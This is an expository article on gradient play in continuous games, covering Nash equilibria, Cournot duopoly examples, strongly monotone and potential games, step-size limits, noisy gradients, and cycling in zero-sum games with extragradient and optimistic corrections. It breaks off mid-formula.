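# Gradient play in competitive games: when it reaches equilibrium and what players need to know about each other

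## Players, gradients and equilibria

In game theory, a game is a situation in which several players each make a choice, and each player's result depends on everyone's choices. Gradient play is one of the simplest ways to play a game. Each player repeatedly makes a small change to its own choice in the direction that would most improve its own result at that moment. The players' choices may settle down, cycle forever or move toward extremes, depending on the game and on what the players can observe.

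Player $i$ picks an action $x_i$, a number or a list of numbers, from a set $X_i$ of allowed actions. It then pays a cost $J_i(x_i, x_{-i})$, where $x_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone else. Every player wants its own cost to be low; for a player who cares about profit, the cost is minus the profit. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of actions $x^*$ from which no player can lower its own cost by changing only its own action:

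$$J_i(x_i^*, x_{-i}^*) \le J_i(x_i, x_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every allowed } x_i.$$

Games of this kind arise wherever separate parties adjust continuous quantities in competition with each other. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* (2024) gives two standard examples, firms choosing how much to produce and players routing traffic through a shared network. *Distributed Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Energy Sharing Games* (2019) treats energy sharing on power grids as a game. Bianchi's *Equilibrium seeking in games under partial-decision information* (2023) is motivated by groups of self-driving vehicles and by robots that spread out to cover an area. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, brought two cases from machine learning into the same framework. One is adversarial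 training, where, for example, one neural network produces fake images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. The other is multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment.

### Two firms and one price

The example that runs through what follows is a small version of a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, with the owners of two mineral springs in mind. Two firms sell the same good. Firm 1 chooses a quantity $q_1$ and firm 2 a quantity $q_2$, neither below zero. The price is $12 - q_1 - q_2$, so each extra unit from either firm lowers the price for both, and production is free. Firm 1's cost is minus its revenue:

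$$J_1(q_1, q_2) = -q_1(12 - q_1 - q_2) = q_1^2 + q_1 q_2 - 12 q_1,$$

and firm 2's is the same with the labels swapped.

Suppose firm 2 makes 4 units. Firm 1 then earns $q_1(8 - q_1)$, which is largest at $q_1 = 4$. Likewise, 4 is firm 2's best output when firm 1 makes 4, so $q_1 = q_2 = 4$ is a Nash equilibrium, with a price of 4 and a profit of 16 each. If each made 3, the price would be 6 and both would earn more, at 18 each. But a firm whose rival makes 3 can earn 20.25 by making 4.5, so an agreement to make 3 each would not hold without something outside the game to enforce it.

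### The update and where it stops

The gradient $\nabla_i J_i(x)$ is the rate at which player $i$'s cost changes as it varies its own action while the others stand still. In gradient play all players move at once, each by the rule

$$x_i \leftarrow \Pi\left[x_i - \eta \nabla_i J_i(x)\right].$$

The step size $\eta$ is a small positive number. The projection $\Pi$ replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it, so a firm whose step would take it to a negative quantity produces zero instead.

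Stacking all the players' gradients into one vector gives the game gradient $F$, which most of the literature calls the pseudogradient. For the two firms,

$$F(q) = \begin{pmatrix} 2q_1 + q_2 - 12 \\ q_1 + 2q_2 - 12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both entries are zero only at $(4, 4)$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and both firms starting at 0, each firm's quantity goes 0, 1.2, 2.04, 2.63, and its distance to 4 shrinks by 30% at each step. With $\eta = 1$, the step is too large, and firms that start at 3 jump to 6 and then to 0.

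A stationary point is a point that this update leaves where it is. If no player is at the edge of its allowed set, that means $F(x^*) = 0$. At an edge the gradient can be nonzero, provided that the step it asks for leads straight out of the set and the projection undoes it. Say firm 1 has a factory that can make only 3 units. The point $(3, 4.5)$ is then stationary: firm 1's gradient there is $-1.5$, which would push it to produce more, and it has no room to do so. For convex allowed sets (sets that contain the straight line between any two of their points) one condition covers both cases:

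$$\langle \nabla_i J_i(x^*), y_i - x_i^* \rangle \ge 0 \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every allowed } y_i.$$

In words, no player has a small move available that lowers its cost to first order.

A Nash equilibrium rules out large moves as well as small ones, so it asks for more. The gap closes when each cost is convex in the player's own action, meaning that its graph, with the others held fixed, never falls below any of its tangents. Then for any allowed $y_i$,

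$$J_i(y_i, x_{-i}^*) \ge J_i(x^*) + \langle \nabla_i J_i(x^*), y_i - x_i^* \rangle \ge J_i(x^*).$$

The first inequality follows from convexity and the second from stationarity. Together they give the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Under these conditions, stationary points and Nash equilibria coincide, as Sharma (2025) notes in *Small-Gain Nash*. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that games of this type have an equilibrium. He worked with payoffs, for which the matching condition is concavity.

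The argument's first step fails without convexity, because a player's gradient can be zero at an action that is not its best. For example, a player whose cost is $-x_1^2$ has a zero gradient at $x_1 = 0$, so gradient play leaves it there, even though that is its worst action. Paek (2026), in *Bessel Function Analysis of Nesterov's ODE in N-Player Quadratic Games*, states that in games with quadratic costs, a zero of $F$ is a Nash equilibrium if every player's cost is convex in its own action, and otherwise it is only a stationary point.

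### How this differs from gradient descent

With a single player, gradient play is ordinary gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks. Each sufficiently small step lowers the player's cost, so the cost measures progress. With two players, cost no longer reliably measures progress. If both firms produce 3 units, each earns 18 and has a gradient of $-3$, so with $\eta = 0.1$ each moves up to 3.3. A firm that moved alone would earn 18.81, but when both move, each earns 17.82. Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates*, attribute this to the coupling between the players, which can make a player's cost rise even as it follows the gradient of that cost.

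The two firms do have a substitute. The function

$$\varphi(q) = q_1^2 + q_2^2 + q_1 q_2 - 12(q_1 + q_2)$$

has $F$ as its gradient, so gradient play in this game amounts to gradient descent on $\varphi$. The step from $(3,3)$ to $(3.3, 3.3)$ lowers $\varphi$ from $-45$ to $-46.53$, on the way to its minimum of $-48$ at $(4,4)$. Neither firm's profit nor their total profit behaves this way. Game theorists call $\varphi$ a potential, and games that have one potential games. They are special. According to Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Cournot's model has an exact potential only when the price is a linear function of total output, as it is here.

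A small change destroys it. Let firm 1 be a fashion brand and firm 2 an imitator. The imitator's sales cheapen the brand, whose price stays $12 - q_1 - q_2$, while the brand's sales make the style popular, so that the imitator's price is $12 + q_1 - q_2$. Start with neither producing and follow the money round a loop:

- The brand makes one unit and gains 11.
- The imitator makes one unit and gains 12.
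- The brand withdraws its unit and loses 10.
- The imitator withdraws its unit and loses 11.

The quantities are back where they started, but the movers' gains sum to 2. No single function of the quantities can match every mover's gain, because its value would have to change while the quantities stayed the same. In the original game, the gains around the same loop are 11, 10, $-10$ and $-11$, which sum to zero. Yildiz lists the general test that a game has an exact potential precisely when the movers' gains sum to zero around every closed loop of four such moves.

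For smooth costs there is a quicker check, which uses the game Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of $F$. (Some authors call it the game Hessian.) For the two firms and for the brand and its imitator it is, respectively,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the first matrix is symmetric. In gradient descent on one function, the corresponding matrix is always symmetric because the order of differentiation does not matter. In a game, the top right entry comes from player 1's cost and the bottom left from player 2's, so the two need not be equal. If they are equal everywhere, the game has a potential.

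The Jacobian also determines how gradient play behaves near an equilibrium. If $e$ is the players' small displacement from the equilibrium and $J$ is the Jacobian there, then gradient play with very small steps approximately follows $\dot e = -Je$. The matrix $J$ is the sum of a symmetric part $S = (J + J^\top)/2$ and an antisymmetric part $A = (J - J^\top)/2$. The squared length of $e$ changes at the rate $-2e^\top S e$, which does not depend on $A$. So the symmetric part pulls the players in or pushes them away, and the antisymmetric part only rotates them, as *A Low-Rank Symplectic Gradient Adjustment Method for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2025) observes. For the brand and the imitator, $S$ is twice the identity matrix, so the pull is equally strong in every direction. They spiral into their equilibrium at $(2.4, 7.2)$ because $A$ turns them as they approach. Theorists first proved convergence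 for strongly monotone games, in which the inward pull has at least some fixed positive strength at every point.

In general, the equilibrium attracts nearby play if every eigenvalue of $J$ has a positive real part. The two firms have eigenvalues 1 and 3, and the brand and imitator have $2 \pm i$, where the imaginary part makes play rotate around the equilibrium. Gradient descent never circles a minimum in this way because its matrix is symmetric and so has only real eigenvalues. Methods borrowed from optimisation can therefore diverge in games. Paek studied the continuous-time form of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which adds momentum to speed up descent, and proved that in quadratic games it diverges exponentially from almost every starting point if any eigenvalue is not a nonnegative real number. For the brand and the imitator, Paek's formula gives a growth rate of about 0.34,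 even though plain gradient play converges in the same game.

### What a player has to know

To compute its gradient, firm 1 needs its own cost function and firm 2's quantity, but not firm 2's cost function. The economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell called learning rules with this property uncoupled. Under their definition, as stated in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026), a player's update may depend on what everyone is doing and on its own payoff function, but not on the other players' payoff functions.

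A player can sometimes compute its gradient without observing the other players' actions. Firm 1's gradient, $2q_1 + q_2 - 12$, equals its own quantity minus the market price. A firm that knows that every extra unit lowers the price by 1 can therefore follow gradient play using only its own quantity and the price.

In many engineered systems, a player's cost depends on everyone's actions, but the player exchanges messages only with a few neighbours on a communication network. Control theorists call this partial-decision information. Each player knows its own cost function and keeps estimates of the actions it cannot see, updating them with its neighbours' messages. *Safe Distributed Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that the messages must bring all the players' lists of estimates into agreement, because each list then contains the true actions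 and each player can compute the correct gradient from its list.

Players have the least information under payoff-only feedback, also called bandit feedback, where each player sees only the payoff from its own action and not the gradient. *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback* (2021) gives the example of Cournot competition, where each firm knows its own production cost and sees the market price, but doesn't know how the price responds to output. The firm can compute its profit from the price, but not its gradient. A player in this position has to try slightly different actions and infer the slope from the results. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) uses the term "completely uncoupled" for rules that use only a player's own past actions and payoffs.

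These levels describe the information a player needs from the others. A rule that needs little can still reveal a lot about the player using it. Suppose firm 1 has a secret production cost of 1 per unit. Both firms are making 3 units, and firm 2 knows the price formula and firm 1's step size of 0.1. When firm 1 moves to 3.2, firm 2 divides the move by the step size and finds a gradient of $-2$. With free production the gradient would have been $-3$, so the difference of 1 is the secret cost, which firm 1 revealed even though it followed an uncoupled rule.

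Players who observe only their own payoffs can also reveal information through their experiments. In *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026) analysed a standard method in which each player adds a small random trial move to its action and shifts towards the trials that gave better results. They let one player add to its own action a multiple of a signal correlated with the other's trial moves. In the two-firm market, suppose firm 2 sees each of firm 1's trials and copies half of it. When firm 1 tries producing more, so does firm 2. The price then drops further than firm 1's own output would explain, and firm 1 underestimates the profit from extra output. By their formula, the firms end up near quantities of 3 and 4.5 instead of 4 and 4. Firm 2's profit rises from 16 to 20.25, while firm 1's falls from 16 to 13.5. Smaller trial moves do not remove the bias, though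 Tang and colleagues suggest that firm 1 could defend itself by masking its trials with further noise.

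## Strongly monotone games, where gradient play converges (1965 onwards)

In his 1965 paper on concave games, Rosen also asked when a game has only one equilibrium and whether players following their gradients will reach it. Convex costs guarantee neither. Suppose that in the two-firm market each unit from one firm lowers the other's price by 3 instead of 1. Firm 1's cost is then $q_1^2 + 3q_1q_2 - 12q_1$, which is still convex in $q_1$, but the market now has three equilibria. Both firms can make 2.4 units, or either firm can make 6 and the other nothing, because 6 units from a rival push a firm's price below zero before it sells anything.

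Rosen therefore added a condition called diagonal strict concavity. For costs instead of payoffs, it reads

$$\langle F(x) - F(y), x - y \rangle > 0 \quad \text{for all } x \ne y.$$

To check it, take any two joint actions, multiply the change in each player's gradient by the change in its action, and add up the products. If only one player moves, the condition says that its cost is strictly convex in its own action. It asks for more than that because all the players may move at once. In the altered market, going from $(2.4, 2.4)$ to $(3.4, 1.4)$ changes firm 1's gradient by $-1$ and firm 2's by $+1$. The sum is $-2$, so the condition fails. (Rosen also allowed a positive weight on each player's term, which matters for non-monotone games.)

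The condition rules out a second equilibrium in two lines. If $x^*$ and $y^*$ were both equilibria, neither would offer a first-order improvement towards the other, so

$$\langle F(x^*), y^* - x^* \rangle \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \langle F(y^*), x^* - y^* \rangle \ge 0.$$

Adding the two gives $\langle F(x^*) - F(y^*), x^* - y^* \rangle \le 0$, which contradicts the condition unless $x^* = y^*$.

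Rosen's theorem also covers games in which one player's choice limits another's, but these games can have more than one equilibrium. Suppose the two original firms ship through a pipeline that carries 6 units in all. Both $(3,3)$ and $(2,4)$ are equilibria, since neither firm wants to ship less and neither can ship more. Room for one more unit is worth about 3 to each firm at $(3,3)$, but 4 to firm 1 and 2 to firm 2 at $(2,4)$. Rosen's uniqueness result for shared limits applies to the equilibrium at which these values have a fixed ratio. For a ratio of one, that equilibrium is $(3,3)$.

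Rosen modeled players who are not yet at equilibrium with a system of differential equations in which each player's action moves continuously along the gradient of that player's own payoff. He proved that in a strictly concave game this system reaches the unique equilibrium from every starting point. Uniqueness alone does not guarantee convergence, and *The relationship between stability and uniqueness* recounts an early counterexample that Scarf gave in 1960. Later authors found conditions under which a unique Cournot equilibrium does attract gradient dynamics.

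### Monotone and strongly monotone games

Imagine two runs of the same game, both following gradient play in continuous time from different starting points $x$ and $y$. While no player is at the edge of its allowed set, half the squared distance between the runs changes at the rate $-\langle F(x) - F(y), x - y \rangle$. The sign and size of that inner product give three grades of game:

- In a monotone game it is never negative, so the two runs never drift apart.
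- In a strictly monotone game it is positive whenever $x \ne y$, so the runs always get closer. This is Rosen's condition, as Jordan, Lin and Zhou (2023), in *Adaptive, Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Strongly Monotone and Exp-Concave Games*, point out.
- In a strongly monotone game it is at least $\mu\|x - y\|^2$ for some fixed $\mu > 0$, so the distance shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\mu t}$.

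A run that starts at the equilibrium stays there, so any other run must approach it. For smooth costs, $\mu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of the game Jacobian over all points. It is 1 for the two firms and 2 for the brand and its imitator. In the altered market it is $-1$, so that game is not monotone.

### The contraction proof

Real players take steps of a finite size, and a step can overshoot. The proof that play converges with small steps also uses the Lipschitz constant $L$ of $F$, which limits how fast the gradients can change: $\|F(x) - F(y)\| \le L\|x - y\|$.

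Let $x$ be the current joint action and $x'$ the next one. The equilibrium is a stationary point, so the update leaves it in place:

$$x' = \Pi[x - \eta F(x)], \qquad x^* = \Pi[x^* - \eta F(x^*)].$$

Projecting two points onto a convex set never increases the distance between them. Dropping the projections and expanding the square therefore gives

$$\|x' - x^*\|^2 \le \|x - x^*\|^2 - 2\eta\langle F(x) - F(x^*), x - x^* \rangle + \eta^2\|F(x) - F(x^*)\|^2.$$

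Strong monotonicity makes the middle term at least as negative as $-2\eta\mu\|x - x^*\|^2$. The Lipschitz constant limits the last term to $\eta^2L^2\|x - x^*\|^2$. So

$$\|x' - x^*\|^2 \le (1 - 2\eta\mu + \eta^2L^2)\,\|x - x^*\|^2.$$

The factor is below 1 when $0 < \eta < 2\mu/L^2$, and then the distance to equilibrium shrinks at least geometrically from any starting point. The factor is smallest at $\eta = \mu/L^2$, where it equals $1 - \mu^2/L^2$. If $\mu = 0$, it exceeds 1 for every step size and the argument doesn't establish convergence, so games that are monotone but not strongly monotone need separate treatment.

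For the two firms, $\mu = 1$ and $L = 3$, so the proof covers step sizes below $2/9$. With $\eta = 0.1$, it guarantees that the distance to equilibrium shrinks by at least 5.7% per step. Firms that start at $(0,0)$ close 30% of the distance at each step, because both are off by the same amount. Such an error lies along the Jacobian's eigenvector with eigenvalue 3, so each step multiplies it by $1 - 0.1 \times 3$. An error in how the firms split the market lies along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, so it shrinks by only 10% per step. For example, firms at $(6,2)$, where total output is already right, move to $(5.8, 2.2)$.

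The same calculation gives the true limit on the step size. Each update multiplies the two kinds of error by $1 - 3\eta$ and $1 - \eta$, and both factors lie strictly between $-1$ and 1 exactly when $\eta < 2/3$. At $\eta = 2/3$, firms that start at 3 units each alternate between 3 and 5 forever. The proof's limit of $2/9$ is a third of the true limit in this game.

The proof's limit on the step size is not too cautious in general, however. For the brand and the imitator, $\mu = 2$ and $L = \sqrt5$, so the proof allows steps below 0.8. Their Jacobian stretches every displacement by exactly $\sqrt5$, which turns each inequality in the proof into an equality, and away from the edges play fails to converge at 0.8. A proof that uses only $\mu$ and $L$ must cover both markets. Near an equilibrium, Chasnov and colleagues get the exact limit from the Jacobian's eigenvalues $\lambda_j$. It is the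 smallest positive $\eta$ at which the largest $|1 - \eta\lambda_j|$ reaches 1.

### More firms, smaller steps

Now let $n$ firms share the market at a price of 12 minus their total output $Q$. Firm $i$'s gradient is $q_i + Q - 12$, and each firm makes $12/(n+1)$ units at equilibrium. The Jacobian has 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1, for errors in how the firms split the market, and $n + 1$, for errors in total output.

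The smallest eigenvalue stays at 1 however many firms enter, so the game remains strongly monotone with $\mu = 1$ and has a single equilibrium. The largest eigenvalue grows with $n$ because all the firms respond at once to the same shortage or glut, each as if it were the only one. Gradient play converges only if $\eta < 2/(n+1)$, which gives the bound of $2/3$ found above when there are two firms.

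A step of 0.1 therefore works with 18 firms but fails with 19 or more, even though each firm's technology is the same as it was with two firms. With 19 firms, the equilibrium output is 0.6 each. Firms that start at zero all raise output to 1.2, which oversupplies the market, so they all cut back to zero and repeat the cycle forever.

Small steps also slow convergence. With 99 firms, a step of 0.01 corrects the total output in a single round, but it shrinks the gaps between firms' outputs by only 1% per round, so halving them takes 69 rounds.

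Gradient play is uncoupled, meaning that no firm uses another's cost function, but choosing a step size that works requires knowledge of the whole game. Here a firm must know how many rivals it has. In other games it would need $\mu$ and $L$, which depend on everyone's costs. Results for more complicated settings also require this kind of knowledge. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence for Continuous Games with Coupled Inequality Constraints* (2022) derives step-size limits that depend on both constants, the number of players, the communication network and the shared constraint. According to the paper, these limits are not tight and larger steps may work better.

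### Unequal learning rates

Independent players have no reason to choose the same step size. Let player $i$ use its own fixed step $\eta_i$. The contraction proof survives if the distance to equilibrium counts each player's error in proportion to $1/\eta_i$:

$$V(x) = \sum_i \frac{\|x_i - x_i^*\|^2}{\eta_i}.$$

Repeating the earlier steps for each player and adding up gives

$$V(x') \le V(x) - (2\mu - \eta_{\max}L^2)\,\|x - x^*\|^2,$$

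where $\eta_{\max}$ is the largest step. So the players converge if the largest step is below $2\mu/L^2$, however much smaller the others are.

This argument requires the ratios between players' steps to stay fixed. Yousefian, Nedić and Shanbhag (2013), in *A distributed adaptive steplength stochastic approximation method for monotone stochastic Nash Games*, let each player choose its own sequence of shrinking steps, so the ratios can vary from round to round. Their proof requires the largest step in a round to exceed the smallest by less than a fraction $\mu/L$ of the smallest, which is a third for two firms and 5% for 19 firms. This condition is sufficient but may be stricter than necessary. Players who choose their steps independently still have to coordinate them roughly to meet it.

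In a strongly monotone game, unequal steps change the players' path but not where they end up. Chasnov and colleagues found that unequal learning rates bend the path in the slower player's favour, and suggested that learning slowly is the better choice. In the two-firm market, whether the slower firm does better depends on the starting point. Suppose firm 1 uses a step of 0.2 and firm 2 a step of 0.1. If both start at zero, firm 1 expands faster into the unserved market, and after one step it earns 20.16 against firm 2's 10.08. If both start at 6, where the price is zero, firm 1 cuts its output more, and after one step it earns 8.64 against firm 2's 9.72.

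### Noisy gradients

So far every player has known its gradient exactly. Often a player has only an estimate, which is right on average but wrong on any given day. Jordan and colleagues give the example of a shop that stocks a perishable product. The shop sees how much it sold but not how many customers it turned away, so it cannot compute what its decision cost, but it can still estimate the gradient. If stock is left over, the shop wasted the purchase price $c$ of the last unit, so the estimate is $c$. If the shop sold out, one more unit would have earned the selling price $p$ less the purchase price, so the estimate is $c - p$. On average, the estimate equals the true gradient.

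With a fixed step, noise keeps the players moving around the equilibrium indefinitely. If the expected squared length of the noise is at most $\sigma^2$, the contraction inequality gains a term $\eta^2\sigma^2$ each round, and the expected squared error settles below

$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2\mu - \eta L^2}.$$

Smaller steps reduce this leftover error but slow the approach. The usual remedy is to shrink the steps over time, keeping their sum infinite so that the players can travel any distance, and the sum of their squares finite to limit the accumulated noise. Yousefian and colleagues proved that the players then converge to the equilibrium with probability 1 if the players' step sizes are close enough to each other.

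How fast the players converge depends on the constant multiplying $1/t$ in their step size. Jordan and colleagues report that with a step of $1/(\mu t)$ in round $t$, the expected squared error after $T$ rounds is at most $4G^2/(\mu^2T)$, where $G^2$ is an upper bound on the expected squared length of the noisy gradient. No method can improve on the $1/T$ rate in general. But a player who does not know $\mu$ can choose too small a constant. In the two-firm market, where $\mu = 1$, firms using a step of $0.1/t$ would need about five billion rounds to cut the gap between their outputs to a tenth of its initial size, even without noise.

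Jordan and colleagues removed the need to know $\mu$. In their method, AdaOGD, each player draws a random whole number every round and records the largest number $M$ it has drawn so far. Its step is $\sqrt{1 + M}/t$. Because $M$ keeps growing, $\sqrt{1 + M}$ eventually becomes large enough for any $\mu$, but it grows so slowly that the steps still shrink. This method slows the convergence rate by a factor of $\log^3 T$. The players need no coordination, but their allowed sets must be bounded, and each must know in advance roughly how many rounds there will be, because that number sets the distribution of the draws.

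Al Taha, Rokade and Parise (2024), in *Learning in Time-Varying Monotone Network Games with Dynamic Populations*, studied network games in which each player takes part in a given round only with some probability, and the links between players are also random. Absent players keep their previous actions. They showed that this amounts to noisy gradient play in a game with averaged costs, where a player who takes part half the time in effect uses half the step size. If the averaged game is strongly monotone, the actions converge to its equilibrium. With high probability, that point is also close to an equilibrium of the game played in any one round.

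All these results assume noise with finite variance and no long-range dependence. Chandak, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy-Tailed and Long-Range Dependent Noise in Stochastic Approximation*, dropped these assumptions one at a time. They kept $F$ strongly monotone and Lipschitz, let players choose any real numbers as actions, and used steps of the form $\beta/(k + K_0)$ in round $k$, with $\beta$ and $K_0$ large enough.

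- Heavy-tailed noise is occasionally so large that its variance is infinite, as with price spikes in electricity markets. If the errors are independent and only their $p$-th moment is finite, for some $p$ between 1 and 2, then $\mathbb{E}\|x_k - x^*\|^p$ falls at least as fast as $k^{-(p-1)}$.
- Long-range dependent noise has finite variance, but today's error still resembles errors from long ago. If the correlation between errors $h$ rounds apart fades like $h^{-\delta}$, for some $\delta$ between 0 and 1, then the expected squared error falls at least as fast as $k^{-\delta}$.

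Under ordinary noise, cutting the typical error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds. By these bounds, it takes about 1,000 times as many under heavy-tailed noise with $p = 1.5$, and about 10,000 times as many under long-memory noise with $\delta = 0.5$.

The usual proof breaks down in both cases. It adds up the expected squares of the noise, which are infinite under heavy tails. It also assumes that today's noise is unrelated to the players' current actions, but with long memory those actions depend on past noise that is related to today's. Chandak and colleagues instead tracked a running average of the noise and subtracted it from the players' actions. The average fluctuates much less than the noise itself, and the remainder contracts towards the equilibrium as before. The subtraction happens only in the proof, and the players follow ordinary gradient play.

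They tested this on 12 wireless links that divide their transmission power among four channels, each trying to maximise its own data rate. They kept the interference between links weak so that the game was strongly monotone. Over 1,000 runs, heavier tails slowed convergence. With the heaviest tails, where the mean was not finite and the theorem did not apply, play did not appear to converge. The links had power limits, so their updates included a projection, which the theorems do not cover. The experiment suggests, but does not prove, that the results extend to games with limits on actions.

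### Potential games

Gradient play also converges in a second classical family, potential games, for a different reason. There a single function $\varphi$ records every player's change in cost whenever that player moves alone, so gradient play is gradient descent on $\varphi$. Without limits on the actions, each step satisfies

$$\varphi(x') \le \varphi(x) - \eta\left(1 - \frac{\eta L}{2}\right)\|F(x)\|^2,$$

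so any step below $2/L$ lowers the potential until the players reach a stationary point. The proof does not use monotonicity. It does still use $L$, and for the $n$ firms $2/L$ is the same $2/(n+1)$ as before.

The two families overlap, but neither contains the other. The brand and its imitator play a strongly monotone game with no potential. The altered market, in which each unit a firm produces lowers its rival's price by 3, has the potential $q_1^2 + q_2^2 + 3q_1q_2 - 12(q_1 + q_2)$ but is not monotone. Gradient play with small steps still converges in this market, but its limit depends on the starting point. The equilibrium at $(2.4, 2.4)$ is a saddle point of the potential, and from $(2.5, 2.3)$ with $\eta = 0.1$ the gap between the firms grows by 10% per step until only firm 1 is producing. A convex potential makes the game monotone and rules out such saddle points.

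Some games have both properties. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) uses Rosen's theorems to prove that gradient play converges in a smoothed coordination game, and observes that the players' gradients match those of a potential up to a scaling factor. The players reach an approximate equilibrium of the original game. In *Multi-market Oligopoly of Equal Capacity*, Zhang and Ghanem (2020) studied a version of Cournot's model in which firms divide a fixed capacity among several markets, as drivers divide their time among streets. The unique equilibrium maximizes a potential function, and gradient adjustment reaches it from any starting point. This equilibrium is generally not the best outcome for society, because the potential reflects what each player gains by moving alone and leaves out the harm to everyone else.

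## Cycling in zero-sum games and the look-ahead correction (1976 onwards)

The contraction proof for strongly monotone games does not apply when $\mu = 0$, and in some of those games gradient play fails to reach equilibrium. The simplest example is a zero-sum game, in which one player's cost is always minus the other's. Player 1 chooses any number $x$ and player 2 chooses any number $y$, with costs $xy$ and $-xy$ respectively. If either number is not zero, the other player can lower its cost without limit, so the only equilibrium is $(0,0)$.

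The game gradient is $F = (y, -x)$, and the Jacobian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its symmetric part is zero, so nothing pulls the players in or pushes them out, and in continuous time they circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. Steps of finite size make things worse. Gradient play moves the players to $x' = x - \eta y$ and $y' = y + \eta x$. When both are squared and added, the cross terms cancel:

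$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2).$$

Each step therefore multiplies the distance to equilibrium by $\sqrt{1 + \eta^2}$, which is about 1.005 at $\eta = 0.1$. At that step size, players who start at $(1, 0)$ move to $(1, 0.1)$, then $(0.99, 0.2)$, then $(0.97, 0.299)$. They complete a lap in about 63 steps, and each lap increases their distance from equilibrium by 37%. With $\eta = 0.01$, a lap takes 628 steps and increases the distance by 3%.

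Shrinking the steps over time, which handles noise in strongly monotone games, doesn't help here, because every step, however small, increases the distance from equilibrium. If the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, the distance levels off at some positive value and the players keep circling at that radius. Galina Korpelevich had already noted the problem in *Ekstragradientnyi metod dlia otyskaniia sedlovykh tochek i drugikh zadach* (1976), a paper in a Russian economics journal. In bilinear games (where the cost is linear in each player's action when the other's is fixed), the gradient method doesn't converge for any step length, except in degenerate cases.

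If both players must stay between $-1$ and 1, the projection stops the outward spiral, and they circle close to the edges instead. This version is matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails and player 1 pays when the two match. Here $x$ is player 1's probability of heads minus its probability of tails.

### Diverging, cycling and converging on average

Suppose that the players take turns, so that player 2 sees player 1's new action before moving: $x' = x - \eta y$ and $y' = y + \eta x'$. Substituting these in shows that

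$$x'^2 + y'^2 - \eta x'y' = x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy.$$

For $\eta < 2$ the players therefore stay on one ellipse, neither converging to equilibrium nor diverging. If they start from $(1,0)$ with $\eta = 0.1$, their distance from equilibrium stays between 0.976 and 1.026.

Their average does converge. Player 1's moves are each $-\eta$ times player 2's current action, so after $T$ rounds the total of those moves gives

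$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} y_t = \frac{x_0 - x_T}{\eta T}.$$

On an ellipse the numerator is bounded, so the averages of $x$ and $y$ converge to the equilibrium at zero at the rate $1/T$, although the players never reach it. In simultaneous play without limits on the actions, $x_T$ grows exponentially and the average diverges too.

The link between averages and equilibria holds in zero-sum games generally. A player's regret is the total cost it has incurred minus what it would have incurred by playing the best single action in hindsight every round. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (Tsuchiya, 2025) restates Freund and Schapire's 1999 theorem that after $T$ rounds, the players' average strategies are within (total regret)$/T$ of an equilibrium, so the averages approach equilibrium if regret grows more slowly than $T$. Someone computing a poker strategy can output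 the average. The average is less useful to players who incur costs as they play, because they never receive its payoff. It also has little theoretical backing when costs are not convex, as in the training of competing neural networks. Researchers have therefore studied last-iterate convergence, the convergence of the actions actually played.

### Looking ahead

Korpelevich's remedy was the extragradient step. From the current point, both players take a tentative step, compute their gradients there, and then return and take the real step using those new gradients. For the game $xy$ the tentative point is $(x - \eta y,\; y + \eta x)$, and the real step gives

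$$x' = (1 - \eta^2)x - \eta y, \qquad y' = (1 - \eta^2)y + \eta x.$$

Each round now multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4}$, which is about 0.995 at $\eta = 0.1$, so the players spiral in and halve their distance about every 140 rounds. They converge for any $\eta$ below 1, and fastest at about 0.71, where the factor is 0.866.

The current gradient is at right angles to the line from the players to the equilibrium, so an ordinary step follows the tangent of a circle around the equilibrium and always ends outside it. The tentative point lies a little further round. The gradient there has turned by the same angle, and following it from the original point leads slightly inwards. In the algebra, multiplying by the Jacobian is a quarter turn. The tentative step multiplies by it again, and the two quarter turns make a half turn, which produces the term $-\eta^2(x, y)$ pointing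 back at the equilibrium.

Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods*, explained the step as an approximation of the proximal point method, in which each player uses the gradient at the point where the step will land: $x' = x - \eta y'$ and $y' = y + \eta x'$. This multiplies the distance to equilibrium by $1/\sqrt{1 + \eta^2}$, which is below 1 for every step size. Each player would need to know the other's next action before choosing its own, so the tentative step is used to estimate that action.

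Extragradient requires more coordination between the players than gradient play does. They must make their tentative moves together, see the results and then both return to where they started before making their real moves. If only player 1 looks ahead, it responds to $y + \eta x$, which is exactly the action that player 2 then plays. This is equivalent to taking turns, and the players circle forever.

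### The optimistic step

Popov (1980), in *A modification of the Arrow–Hurwicz method for search of saddle points*, removed the second gradient evaluation. In this method the players make the tentative step with the gradient left over from the previous round. If there are no limits on the actions, the actions they play follow the rule

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta(2g_t - g_{t-1}),$$

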